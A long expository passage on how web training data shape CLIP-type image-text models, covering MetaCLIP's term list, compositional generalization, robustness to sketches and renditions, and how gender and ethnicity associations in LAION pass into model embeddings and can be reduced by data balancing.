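Blocking prompts changes neither the data nor the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) mentions text filters as part of the safety system around the model, and ChatGPT refuses to pass certain requests to DALL·E 3. A search engine built on a CLIP-type model could similarly reject some queries, but the embeddings would still contain whatever the model had learned, and anyone with direct access could use it.

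In 2022 OpenAI also began to intervene when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without stating race or gender. OpenAI reported that after this change, users in its internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Because OpenAI intervened at the level of the whole system, the improvement doesn't show whether the model's own associations had changed. Checking that would require testing the model without the system around it.

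### A list of 500,000 terms

MetaCLIP, which Meta published in 2023, selects image-caption pairs without using an existing CLIP model. Its developers wanted to reconstruct how OpenAI had chosen its data. They compiled 500,000 terms from WordNet, Wikipedia article titles, and frequent Wikipedia words and phrases. A pair can enter the training set only if its caption contains at least one of the terms.

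The method then limits common terms. For a set of 400 million pairs, the cap is 20,000 pairs per term, the same number that OpenAI used. If $n$ captions contain a term, the term selects each of them with probability

$$
\min\left(1, \frac{20{,}000}{n}\right)
$$

and a pair stays if any of its terms selects it. Say that "photo" appears in 50 million captions and "numbat", the name of a small Australian marsupial, in 600. A caption whose only term is "photo" has a 0.04 percent chance of staying, while "photo of a numbat" always stays. The common word therefore still appears more than 20,000 times, because it comes along with rarer ones.

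The PMI result implies that a perfect model's scores would not depend on how common a caption is, so the cap should matter mainly because real models learn rare terms from too few pairs. In Meta's tests, a model trained on Meta's 400 million pairs scored 70.8 percent on ImageNet, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 68.3 percent. But Ghosh and colleagues gained much more from balancing each batch than from using a fixed subset with such caps.

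A Persian caption would match almost nothing on this list, so the Milad Tower would still be missing. MetaCLIP 2 (2025) extends the method to more than 300 languages, with a separate list and cap for each. A single cap would not work, because even the most common words in a small language may appear fewer than 20,000 times. The largest MetaCLIP 2 model scored 0.8 points higher on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart. Training on global data therefore does not have to lower accuracy on Western benchmarks, but avoiding the loss took a large model and more than twice as many training examples.

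The published list also allows people to read what a company counts as worth covering. Munn and Badri (2025), in *Culture machine*, treat it as a codification of culture. They went through the file by hand and with simple counts, and found 1,585 entries marked as films, 1,320 as television series and 203 as video games. About 4,000 entries are events that begin with a year, from the Galveston hurricane of 1900 to the 2026 football World Cup, and sport and violence dominate them. Among the first 100,000 entries, language-detection software identified over 110 languages, but nearly two thirds of the entries were English. (Such software is unreliable on entries of one or two words, so the number of languages is probably too high.)

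Munn and Badri argue that MetaCLIP combines two ways of organising knowledge, a list and an embedding space. Something is either on the list or not, whereas a concept in the embedding space has no definition and gets its identity from being closer to some things than to others. They conclude that the list determines what counts as culture, and that the model's users can't see this happening. Oral tradition and personal relationships, for instance, are hard to capture as a list of names.

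This reading fits one part of Boisnard's idea of a quasi-archive better than anything else in the making of these data sets, because the list is a written rule about which captions may enter. But the boundary is less firm than the reading suggests. The terms only select captions and never become categories in the model. A local festival missing from the list can still get in through a caption that also contains "dance" or "street", although only a small share of the captions matching such common terms are kept. The list therefore makes some things rarer in the training set without excluding them. Munn and Badri studied the list itself and did not train any models, so measuring how much this affects a model's rankings requires experiments like those of Pouget and colleagues.

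## What models recognise beyond the combinations in their data

Boisnard holds that training data do not fix what a model can represent. Combinations that never appear in the data are a hard test of this part of his claim, and there are many of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, charted which adjectives appear with which nouns in LAION-400M and found most of the chart empty. Captions rarely or never mention a "tiny seat" or a "melted apple". Collecting more data can't fill the chart, because a thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives already make a million pairs. A model that recognises a melted apple probably has to combine what it learned from other apples and other melted things.

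### Adding up the parts

Even if "a green house" never appeared in the training captions, its vector should lie near pictures of green houses. Trager, Perera and colleagues, in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that CLIP's vectors for phrases like this are roughly sums of vectors for their parts:

$$
u(\text{green house}) \approx u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}
$$

They calculate the parts by averaging. The vector $u_0$ is the average over a whole set of phrases, and $u_{\text{green}}$ is the average over the phrases that contain "green", minus $u_0$. They call these parts "ideal words", which differ from the vectors that CLIP gives the single words "green" and "house".

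The table shows invented vectors of two numbers each for six phrases.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 6) |
| House | (5, 3) | (5, 4) | (5, 8) |

All six phrases average (3, 4). The two green phrases average (3, 7), so $u_{\text{green}}$ is (0, 3). The three house phrases average (5, 5), so $u_{\text{house}}$ is (2, 1). Adding (3, 4), (0, 3) and (2, 1) gives (5, 8), which is the vector for "green house".

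In this table, changing "bike" to "house" always adds (4, 2). If the entry for "green house" were missing, adding (4, 2) to "green bike" would recover it. A space with this structure therefore has a sensible place for a combination that never appeared in training.

The approximation fails when one word changes the meaning of the other. "Green house" is close to "greenhouse", and when Trager and colleagues gave the phrase to the image generator Stable Diffusion, "house" affected what "green" meant in the pictures. If the encoder placed the phrase at (5, 2) instead of (5, 8), the parts would add up to (5, 4), which matches neither the phrase's actual vector nor the one that the other five phrases imply. Averaging over more objects reduces the effect of such exceptions. When Trager and colleagues calculated the parts from five colours and four objects, the sum produced pictures of green-coloured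 houses.

Trager and colleagues also used the sums to classify photographs from MIT-States, where each label pairs one of 115 states with one of 245 objects. Comparing each photograph with the vectors for all 28,175 full phrases gave the right pair 7.7 percent of the time. Using sums built from only 360 vectors, one for each state and each object, raised this to 11.5 percent. On a set of shoe photographs, the sums did slightly worse than full phrases, with 10.8 percent correct compared with 12.4 percent.

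The same averaging can reduce the influence of a misleading background. On Waterbirds, which tests the classification of birds on land and water, Trager and colleagues averaged each label's vector over phrases for both backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3 to 64.6 percent without retraining. The image embeddings therefore already contained information about the birds that classification with the ordinary captions had not used.

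### What a sum cannot express

Trager and colleagues prove that the text vectors add up exactly only if the model treats the parts as independent given any image (assuming that the image vectors span the space). For a picture of a single object this is reasonable, since one can usually judge its colour and its kind separately. It is wrong for a photograph of a green bike in front of a red house. An image's score with a caption is a dot product, so if the text vectors were exact sums, its four scores would have to satisfy

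$$
s(\text{green bike}) + s(\text{red house}) = s(\text{red bike}) + s(\text{green house})
$$

The model could not score both correct captions above both wrong ones, so binding properties to objects requires departures from the sum. Probes can detect small departures of this kind in CLIP.

However, generalising to unseen combinations seems difficult without some additive structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider simple classifiers trained on a frozen encoder's embeddings of images that show only some combinations of concepts. They require the classifiers to label every other combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever suitable selection of combinations is used for training. For concepts with two values each, they prove that standard training can meet these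 requirements only if the embeddings are sums of parts and the directions for different concepts are at right angles.

They also prove the converse, which shows how few combinations such a space would need for training. Ten two-valued concepts make 1,024 combinations, but classifiers that work on all of them could be trained on just 11, a starting combination and ten others that each change one concept.

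Actual encoders only partly meet the conditions. Across CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of parts explained about 40 to 60 percent of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. The cosine between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, against 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also did better on combinations absent from the classifiers' training data. DINO learns from images alone, so this structure doesn't require captions. But those combinations may have been in the encoders' own training data, so the experiment doesn't show how encoders handle combinations missing from it.

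### Objects that never met in training

For each CLIP model, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* uses captioned photographs from Flickr and COCO whose objects had all appeared in the model's training data, but never all in the same image-text pair. An object counted as appearing only if it was in both the caption and the image, as in Udandarao and colleagues' counts.

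When the models searched for an image from its caption, the right image was among the top ten about as often for new combinations as for familiar ones. When they searched for a caption from an image, new combinations did slightly worse. In both directions, success on new combinations rose steadily with the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies,

$$
f_{\text{avg}} = (f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}
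$$

The researchers chose the geometric mean because a search for two objects may succeed only if the model recognises both, in which case the chances of recognising each one multiply. For example, if dogs appear in a million training pairs and sundials in 100, the geometric mean is 10,000. Making either object ten times as common raises the mean equally, but this takes nine million more pairs for dogs and only 900 more for sundials. An added pair raises the mean more if it shows the rarer object, so balancing the data should help with combinations too.

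This seems to conflict with Qu and Xie's finding that accuracy rises with the PMI of word pairs, but a difference between the tasks explains much of the conflict. Qu and Xie asked a model to name one object, so the second object could only count as evidence for other labels. In a caption search, the right caption names both objects. A muffin may move a photograph of a rifle away from the label "rifle", but it also moves the photograph closer to the caption "a rifle with a muffin on it".

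The retrieval study also uses a broad definition of a new combination. A dog, a canoe and a sundial count as new if no training pair contains all three, even if thousands of pairs contain a dog and a canoe. They still count as new if a training image shows all three but its caption names only the dog. A model may need to recognise only the most distinctive object to place the right image in the top ten. The results are good evidence that CLIP can retrieve images of a combination without a captioned example of the whole combination in its training data, but they don't rule out a moderate effect of familiar pairings.

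### Is it the language or the images?

CLIP became known for recognising sketches, paintings and objects at odd angles, which classifiers trained on ImageNet handled badly. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether this was because learning from language makes a model less dependent on its training images. They kept the images the same and changed how a model learned from them.

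Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on an unusual test set minus the accuracy expected there from an ImageNet-trained classifier with the same score on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Subtracting the expected accuracy prevents a model from looking robust merely because it is more accurate overall.

Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on these texts and an ordinary classifier on the usual labels. The CLIP model was no more robust than the classifier, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

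Fang and colleagues then trained a model with almost no language on 15 million Flickr images, a set on which CLIP does become more robust. The model learned first from the images alone, then from class names that a simple text search had found in 11 percent of the captions. It scored 35.7 percent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the unusual test sets, while CLIP scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent. Changing the wording of the candidate captions did not explain CLIP's robustness, and several contrastive losses produced little or no robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the mix of training images, but they did not establish which property of the mix matters.

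### Removing similar images and whole styles

CLIP might do well on sketches because the web contains near-copies of the test sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1 percent of ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. They combined a deduplicated set of 200 million LAION pairs with ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they then removed every LAION image more similar to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was.

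Removing close matches to the test sketches cut 8.3 million images from the training data, and the accuracy of a newly trained CLIP model on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. An ImageNet-trained classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach only about 14 percent. The close matches therefore accounted for a small part of CLIP's advantage over such a classifier.

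However, removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a dog might still leave thousands of sketches of cats, chairs and other dogs in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore removed whole styles. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural photographs, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels to extract 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, and also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives average accuracy for CLIP models trained on sets of equal size.

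| 57 million training pairs | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half without reducing accuracy on photographs. Adding more photographs did not close the gap. On most rendition tests, models trained only on photographs reached about 40 percent of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION pairs, across training sets of 4 to 57 million pairs.

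The two experiments are consistent, because the pruned training sets of 2023 still contained many renditions. Renditions made up at least 6.4 percent of the set that Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned for all six of their tests at once. CLIP evidently needed sketches or something like them in its training data, but they did not have to closely resemble the test sketches.

Even without renditions in the training data, the model's 17.8 percent accuracy is far above guessing. This figure may be slightly too high. The classifier was set to be right 98 percent of the time when it called an image natural, so about a million other images could have remained in the training set. But models do seem to learn something about drawings from photographs. The more photographs a training set contained, the fewer renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

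### Seeing a style with only some objects

An intermediate case is a style that a model has seen only for certain objects, as when it has seen photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model can recognise a sketched dog. They trained CLIP models on captioned photographs of all the objects and varied the rest of the training set, keeping its total size roughly the same. They tested every model on the same sketches, which showed objects that most of the models had seen only in other styles.

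| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other objects on the label list | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects not on the label list | 27.1% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other objects on the label list | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects not on the label list | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3% |

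Training on paintings, clip art and other non-sketch styles raised accuracy on sketches by about 10 points. More surprisingly, training on sketches of some objects on the label list slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the rest. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of labelling any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data.

PMI accounts for this as it does for backgrounds. In these training sets, the sketch style appeared with some labels and never with the others, so the style of a test sketch of a dog was evidence for "cat". When the training sketches showed only objects that were not among the candidate labels, the style favoured none of the candidates, and accuracy rose by 8 or 9 points. The replacement sketches came from another collection, so their greater variety may explain part of the gain.

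Even the best model trained without sketches of the tested objects scored 7 points below the model trained with them. Another test used Quickdraw, a collection of simple line doodles. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of some objects correctly labelled 50.7 percent of new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7 percent of doodles of other objects.

Some training captions had named the style, which might have led the model to represent doodles separately. Without such captions, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the unseen objects was still only 0.7 percent. Kempf and colleagues then identified the neurons in the image encoder that contributed most to recognising each object in each style. Doodles shared fewer of these neurons with the other styles. The encoder seems to have learned a partly separate way of processing doodles,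 which worked for the objects it had been trained on as doodles but for hardly any others. This evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether forcing the encoder to share more neurons would improve accuracy.

### When a gap becomes a limit

The 1.7 percent on unseen doodles measures only the model's rankings, and a probe might still have distinguished a doodled dog from a doodled chair. In their 2025 experiments, Uselis and colleagues tested networks with and without a probe. They trained ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP models, on simple images with two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. They varied how many of the possible combinations the training set contained. The probes could learn from every combination, including those missing from the network's training.

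| Combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on missing combinations without a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Below 80% | About the level of guessing |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most data sets |

In the middle row, the network often gave wrong answers even though the embeddings held all the necessary information, which fits Boisnard's claim. In the top row, the embeddings themselves held less information about the two properties. His claim therefore holds for moderate gaps in the data but is doubtful for severe ones.

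Quadrupling the number of training images hardly helped, and accuracy on missing combinations stayed 60 to 80 percent lower than on familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity. But in this test each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other, so every heart, for example, was red. Such data cannot show whether a label refers to the shape or the colour, however many red hearts are added. The result shows that repetition cannot replace missing combinations, but web data are seldom so one-sided.

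Uselis and colleagues also prove that if the embeddings are exact sums of suitably independent parts, a classifier needs only two combinations per value. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. The networks trained from scratch needed far more because they first had to learn embeddings with this structure. Pretrained encoders have already learned some of it. With two combinations per value, pretrained CLIP and DINO encoders scored above 90 percent on some properties, with CLIP strongest on colour, but well below that on others.

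A missing word is a more serious gap than a missing combination. A real text encoder computes a vector from the words in a caption, unlike the simplified model of Nguyen and colleagues, in which all concepts without captions share one text vector. A real encoder can therefore place "melted apple" by using "melted" and "apple". It can't do the same for an unfamiliar species name, which is consistent with the failure of Wen and colleagues' from-scratch model on classes missing from its data.

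A missing combination thus usually only lowers accuracy if the model has learned the parts well from varied examples. The model is more seriously limited when it doesn't know the name, or when a style has too little in common with anything else in the training set. If only the name is missing, a user with some labelled pictures can often train a probe on the image embeddings instead. A probe will help little if the image encoder never learned the relevant visual differences, in which case the encoder needs training on images that show them.

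## How associations between people and words pass from data to model

A CLIP-type model has to tell men from women to match a caption such as "a bride and her father". It may also rank "nurse" higher for a photograph of a woman than for a similar photograph of a man, and such differences are still common. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) tested a CLIP image encoder on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. The encoder's predictions differed significantly by gender for 19 occupations and by age for 7.

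If the PMI result holds, these associations should follow how often each word appears with images of each group. Word counts alone cannot test this, because many captions that mention a nurse don't give the nurse's gender. The test also needs labels for the people in the images, which *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides for nearly the whole data set.

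### Labelling 200 million people

About a tenth of LAION-400M's links no longer worked when Girrbach and colleagues downloaded the images in 2022, which left them with 376 million. They ran an object detector to draw a box around each person, and set it to accept doubtful cases so that it would miss few people. An annotator checked 200 images and found no error in 82.5 percent, a box around something that was not a person in 10 percent, and a person without a box in 7.5 percent. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels from software and from people differed too often for smaller boxes. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

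The gender labels record how a person looks to a viewer, not how that person identifies, and they allow only two genders. Three vision-language models sorted three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". The researchers took 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (with a looser rule for "mixed") and used most of them to fine-tune a SigLIP model. This model then labelled all the rest. It matched 97 percent of the agreed labels in a test sample, which left out the presumably harder boxes on which the three models had disagreed. It scored 95 and 90 percent on two outside collections with human labels.

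Ethnicity was harder to label. For each of seven categories, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names and related terms, and took a million boxes from the matching images. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category suggested by the caption. All three matched the caption for 33.5 percent of the boxes in the "Black" category but only 2.7 percent of those in the "Latino" category. A second SigLIP classifier, trained on the boxes they kept, reached 87 percent accuracy.

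Two people then labelled 648 images for comparison. They never labelled someone a man whom the classifier had labelled a woman, or the reverse. The disagreements about gender involved the labels "mixed" and "unclear", and some arose because the classifier had inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. People often disagree about ethnicity, and the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.64 between the classifier and the annotators and 0.65 between the two annotators.

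### Who appears, and with which words

Men account for 42 percent of the boxes and women for 35 percent. The classifier labelled about 28 percent of the people as White, roughly four times as many as it labelled Black, the next largest group. It gave no ethnicity for more than half. Only 17 percent of the images with people show both men and women. A caption describes its whole image, so when an image shows only men, every word in the caption counts as evidence about men.

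Girrbach and colleagues then looked at captions containing any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". They excluded images in which the people's group was mixed or unclear, and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its usual share. If a group's share rises by a fraction $\Delta$, its PMI with crime words is $\ln(1+\Delta)$, shown in the last column.

| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words | PMI |
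|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

People perceived as Middle Eastern thus appear about three times as often in these images as in the data set generally. The captions do not necessarily call them criminals. A photograph of a police chief captioned with news of an arrest also counts, and the list includes "battery", which in a web caption may well mean the electrical kind. The contrastive loss also ignores such differences, and pulls the police chief's photograph towards a caption about an arrest just as it would a photograph of the suspect.

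The general tone of the captions differs in the same direction. Among non-neutral captions, 33 percent of those for men were negative by a word-based sentiment score, compared with 21 percent of those for women and 40 percent of those for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

The researchers also had a vision-language model describe each person, and searched the descriptions for topics typical of each group. Weapons and the military were typical topics in descriptions of Middle Eastern men, as were pregnancy and flowers in descriptions of White women. This is weaker evidence about what CLIP learns, because CLIP was not trained on these descriptions and they partly reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them.

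### From counts to similarities

With the people labelled, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether words that appear mostly with women in the data also lie closer to women in the model. They started from a list of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

For each word, they took the images that show only women or only men and have the word in their caption, then calculated the share that show women. If 1,000 such images have "nurse" in their caption and 850 of them show women, the share is 0.85.

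To get the model's side of the comparison, they embedded the word $c$, a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men, and calculated

$$
d(c) = \frac{\bar{s}_F(c) - \bar{s}_M(c)}{\sigma(c)}
$$

Here $\bar{s}_F(c)$ and $\bar{s}_M(c)$ are the word's average cosine similarities with the images of women and of men, and $\sigma(c)$ is the standard deviation of its similarities with all these images.

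If "nurse" has cosines of 0.26 and 0.24 with two images of women, and 0.22 and 0.20 with two images of men, the averages are 0.25 and 0.21, a difference of 0.04. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four cosines, about 0.022, gives a score of about 1.8. A word equally close to both groups has a score of 0, and a word closer to men has a negative score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores comparable between words whose cosines vary by different amounts.

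The PMI result predicts how the two sides should be related. Treat all images of women as one kind and all images of men as another, and let $f$ be the share of women for the word and $f_0$ their share overall. The word's PMI with women is then $\ln(f/f_0)$ and its PMI with men is $\ln\big((1-f)/(1-f_0)\big)$. In a perfect model with temperature $T$, the difference between the two cosines is

$$
T\left(\ln\frac{f}{1-f} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right)
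$$

If women make up half of the images overall and the temperature is 0.01, "nurse" at 0.85 gets a difference of 0.017, and a word at 0.98 gets 0.039. The curve is nearly straight in the middle and steep at the ends, so a straight line should fit fairly well but not perfectly.

Girrbach and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The fit was closest when the images of men and women also came from LAION-400M, with a correlation of 0.84 and an R² of 0.71. With two other image collections, one of faces, R² was 0.57 and 0.64. They saw similar trends in 12 CLIP models, although the fit was looser for a second word list with more general terms. Fitting a curve instead raised R² by only one to three points.

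LAION's own images give a higher figure, but pictures of faces alone are a better test of whether gender itself affects the score, because they leave out most uniforms and workplaces. Some of the women in LAION's images are presumably nurses in uniform, so "nurse" would be closer to the images of women on average even in a model that ignored gender. The CLIP model had probably also seen LAION's images in training.

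The researchers generated 100 images per word with Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of people who looked female. The R² between these shares and those in LAION-400M was 0.64 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for another. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the researchers used LAION-400M's counts as a stand-in for those of the actual training data.

### What "60–70%" means

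Girrbach and colleagues sum up these results by writing that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of gender bias in the models. The figure is R², the fraction of the variance between words that the line accounts for:

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared distances of the scores from the line}}{\text{sum of squared distances of the scores from their average}}
$$

It measures how well one can predict from the counts alone which words lean towards women, and how strongly they do so compared with other words. It is not the share of the bias that the data caused.

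R² also does not measure the total amount of bias, so the test cannot show whether a model exaggerates the associations in its data. Suppose the images for three words show women 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time. One model gives the words scores of −1, 0 and 1, a second gives −2, 0 and 2, and a third gives −3, −2 and −1. Compared with the first model, the second doubles every association and the third shifts every word towards men, but R² is 1 for all three.

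Some of the remaining 30 to 40 percent must come from labelling errors and from words with few captions, and some may come from indirect co-occurrence, which Girrbach and colleagues did not count and leave to later work. The remainder therefore does not measure what the training method adds.

Another difficulty is that the classifier is itself a CLIP-type model trained on web images. If it tends to classify half-hidden people in overalls as men, it will overcount the men who appear with the word "mechanic". A CLIP model with the same bias will place "mechanic" closer to men, so its associations will match the classifier's counts partly because of a shared error. This effect is probably small for gender, since the human check found no confusion between men and women. It could matter more for ethnicity, where the transfer test was inconclusive because too few words appear often enough with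 people who are not White.

### Balancing the data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different mix of image-text pairs would produce different associations, which counting cannot show. They trained more than 150 models on original and altered versions of Google's private web data, and each CLIP model processed a billion pairs.

They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias means that one group appears more often than another, and association bias means that an occupation is more common among images of one group than of the other. To remove both from the data, they gave every pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and kept it with a probability equal to that weight. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 if not, let $y$ do the same for an occupation, and let $\pi$ be the share of women that one wants. The weights should then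 satisfy

$$
\mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,q\,(s-\pi)\,y\,] = 0
$$

The first condition makes the share of women equal to $\pi$ in the whole set, and the second does the same within the occupation. Suppose there are 1,000 images of men, 10 of them nurses, and 1,000 images of women, 30 of them nurses. Dropping 20 female nurses and 20 men who are not nurses leaves 980 images of men and 980 of women, with 10 nurses in each group. In the real data, the method discarded about 10 percent of the pairs. It identified gender and occupation from both the image and the caption, since either can contain information missing from the other.

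A second version of the data also removed the link between gender and 42 objects, such as briefcases, tools and cars, because these objects could preserve associations indirectly. For example, a cockpit looks like a machine, so if machines appear mostly with men, a model might still link pilots with men after the direct link between them is removed.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used 8,000 ImageNet photographs to measure representation bias, comparing the average probabilities that the models gave to the labels "man" and "woman". Balancing the data reduced the gap, and including the 42 objects in the balancing reduced it further, especially in models with larger embeddings. The effect of the objects fits the PMI result, since a picture of a tool is evidence for "man" if tools appear mostly with men. By the same result, a perfect model would not favour "man" merely because men are more common.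 Girrbach and colleagues, however, attribute CLIP's tendency to treat men as the default to the larger number of men in the data. The balancing experiment cannot show whether they are right, because even balancing without the objects changed the associations as well as the numbers.

The two kinds of bias also responded differently to the order of training. Representation bias depended mostly on the data that a model saw last, even if they made up only a tenth of its training. Association bias rose or fell gradually with the time spent on each version of the data, whichever came first. A developer could therefore correct representation bias with a short final round on balanced data, but would do better to balance the data from the start to reduce association bias. Including the 42 objects weakened the reduction in association bias, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions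 at once.

In a larger test, the researchers trained SigLIP models on ten billion examples of filtered data, with and without balancing (objects included). They showed each model one image of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
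|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP (people in everyday scenes) | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A difference of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69 percent of the time and the other 31 percent. After balancing, the split on the same images was still about 65 to 35. Changing the training pairs changed the associations, which is causal evidence that the correlation in LAION could not provide. But most of the strongest association remained. The rest could still come from the data, because the method balances only the links that its classifiers and word lists detect, and it had to compromise between competing conditions.

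Balancing had no significant effect on how well CLIP models recognised men and women. It did change how much gender affected the way they ranked occupations.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. In the CLIP models, balancing improved classification on average but made matching images with captions worse. The researchers traced both effects to a drop of about 25 percent in the number of adults that an object detector found in the training images. About 40 percent of the captions in COCO mention people, while ImageNet has few labels for them. Removing images and captions of people at random, instead of balancing, also improved classification and worsened matching. Replacing words such as "female" with "person", which keeps the image and its caption in the training set, largely avoided these effects.

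The SigLIP models trained on filtered data showed no such drop in accuracy. ImageNet accuracy was 77.0 percent without balancing and 77.5 percent with it, and the share of COCO photographs whose caption appeared among the top five results rose from 86.0 to 87.1 percent.

### Data, scale and design

Before anyone had labelled the people in LAION, researchers could only compare finished models. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B, using photographs of 597 people who had reported their own race and gender. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that larger data sets can amplify stereotypes, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* compared 43 CLIP models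 and found that impressions of traits nobody can see in a face, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest data set. Models also reflected an impression more strongly when people shared it more widely.

Later comparisons do not show that more data always means more bias. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, using the same two sizes of image encoder. One of its measures is the relative difference between the rates at which a model applies crime labels to men and to women. Rates of 12 percent for one group and 8 percent for the other give a score of 0.5.

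| Image encoder and test images | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (ViT-B/32), FairFace | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Large (ViT-L/14), FairFace | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
| Small (ViT-B/32), PATA | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Large (ViT-L/14), PATA | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.24 |

The larger encoder was less skewed than the small one when trained on OpenAI's data, but more skewed when trained on LAION-400M. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the score in three rows and lowered it in the fourth. The source of the data clearly matters here, although the two groups trained their models separately and may have done other things differently.

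These scores do not measure how often a model applies a harmful label. OpenAI's large model gave crime labels to 13 percent of the FairFace portraits, at almost the same rate for men and women. The large LAION-400M model gave them to only 3 percent, but more than three times as often for one gender as for the other.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied 131 models trained on 26 data sets. They used a score much like $d$ to measure whether one group lies closer than another to pleasant words or images. A positive score matches a documented human association, such as preferring flowers to insects, young people to old people or White people to Black people. In a regression on 3,406 such scores, the family of data sets a model had trained on significantly predicted the score, but architecture,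 number of parameters and number of training pairs did not.

Most data-set families raised the score by 0.31 to 0.40 compared with CC-12M, whose builders had replaced people's names with the word "person". The strictly filtered DFN sets raised it by 0.61, and Ghate and colleagues conclude from this that filtering for quality makes social bias worse. This conclusion is less secure than the general finding about data sets, because the regression pools social groups with flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. Models that performed better on other tasks also had stronger associations for these harmless categories, so DFN's score may be higher partly because its models had learned more about what people find pleasant. Each family also comes in only a few sizes, so once the regression accounts for family, there is little information left for estimating the effect of size.

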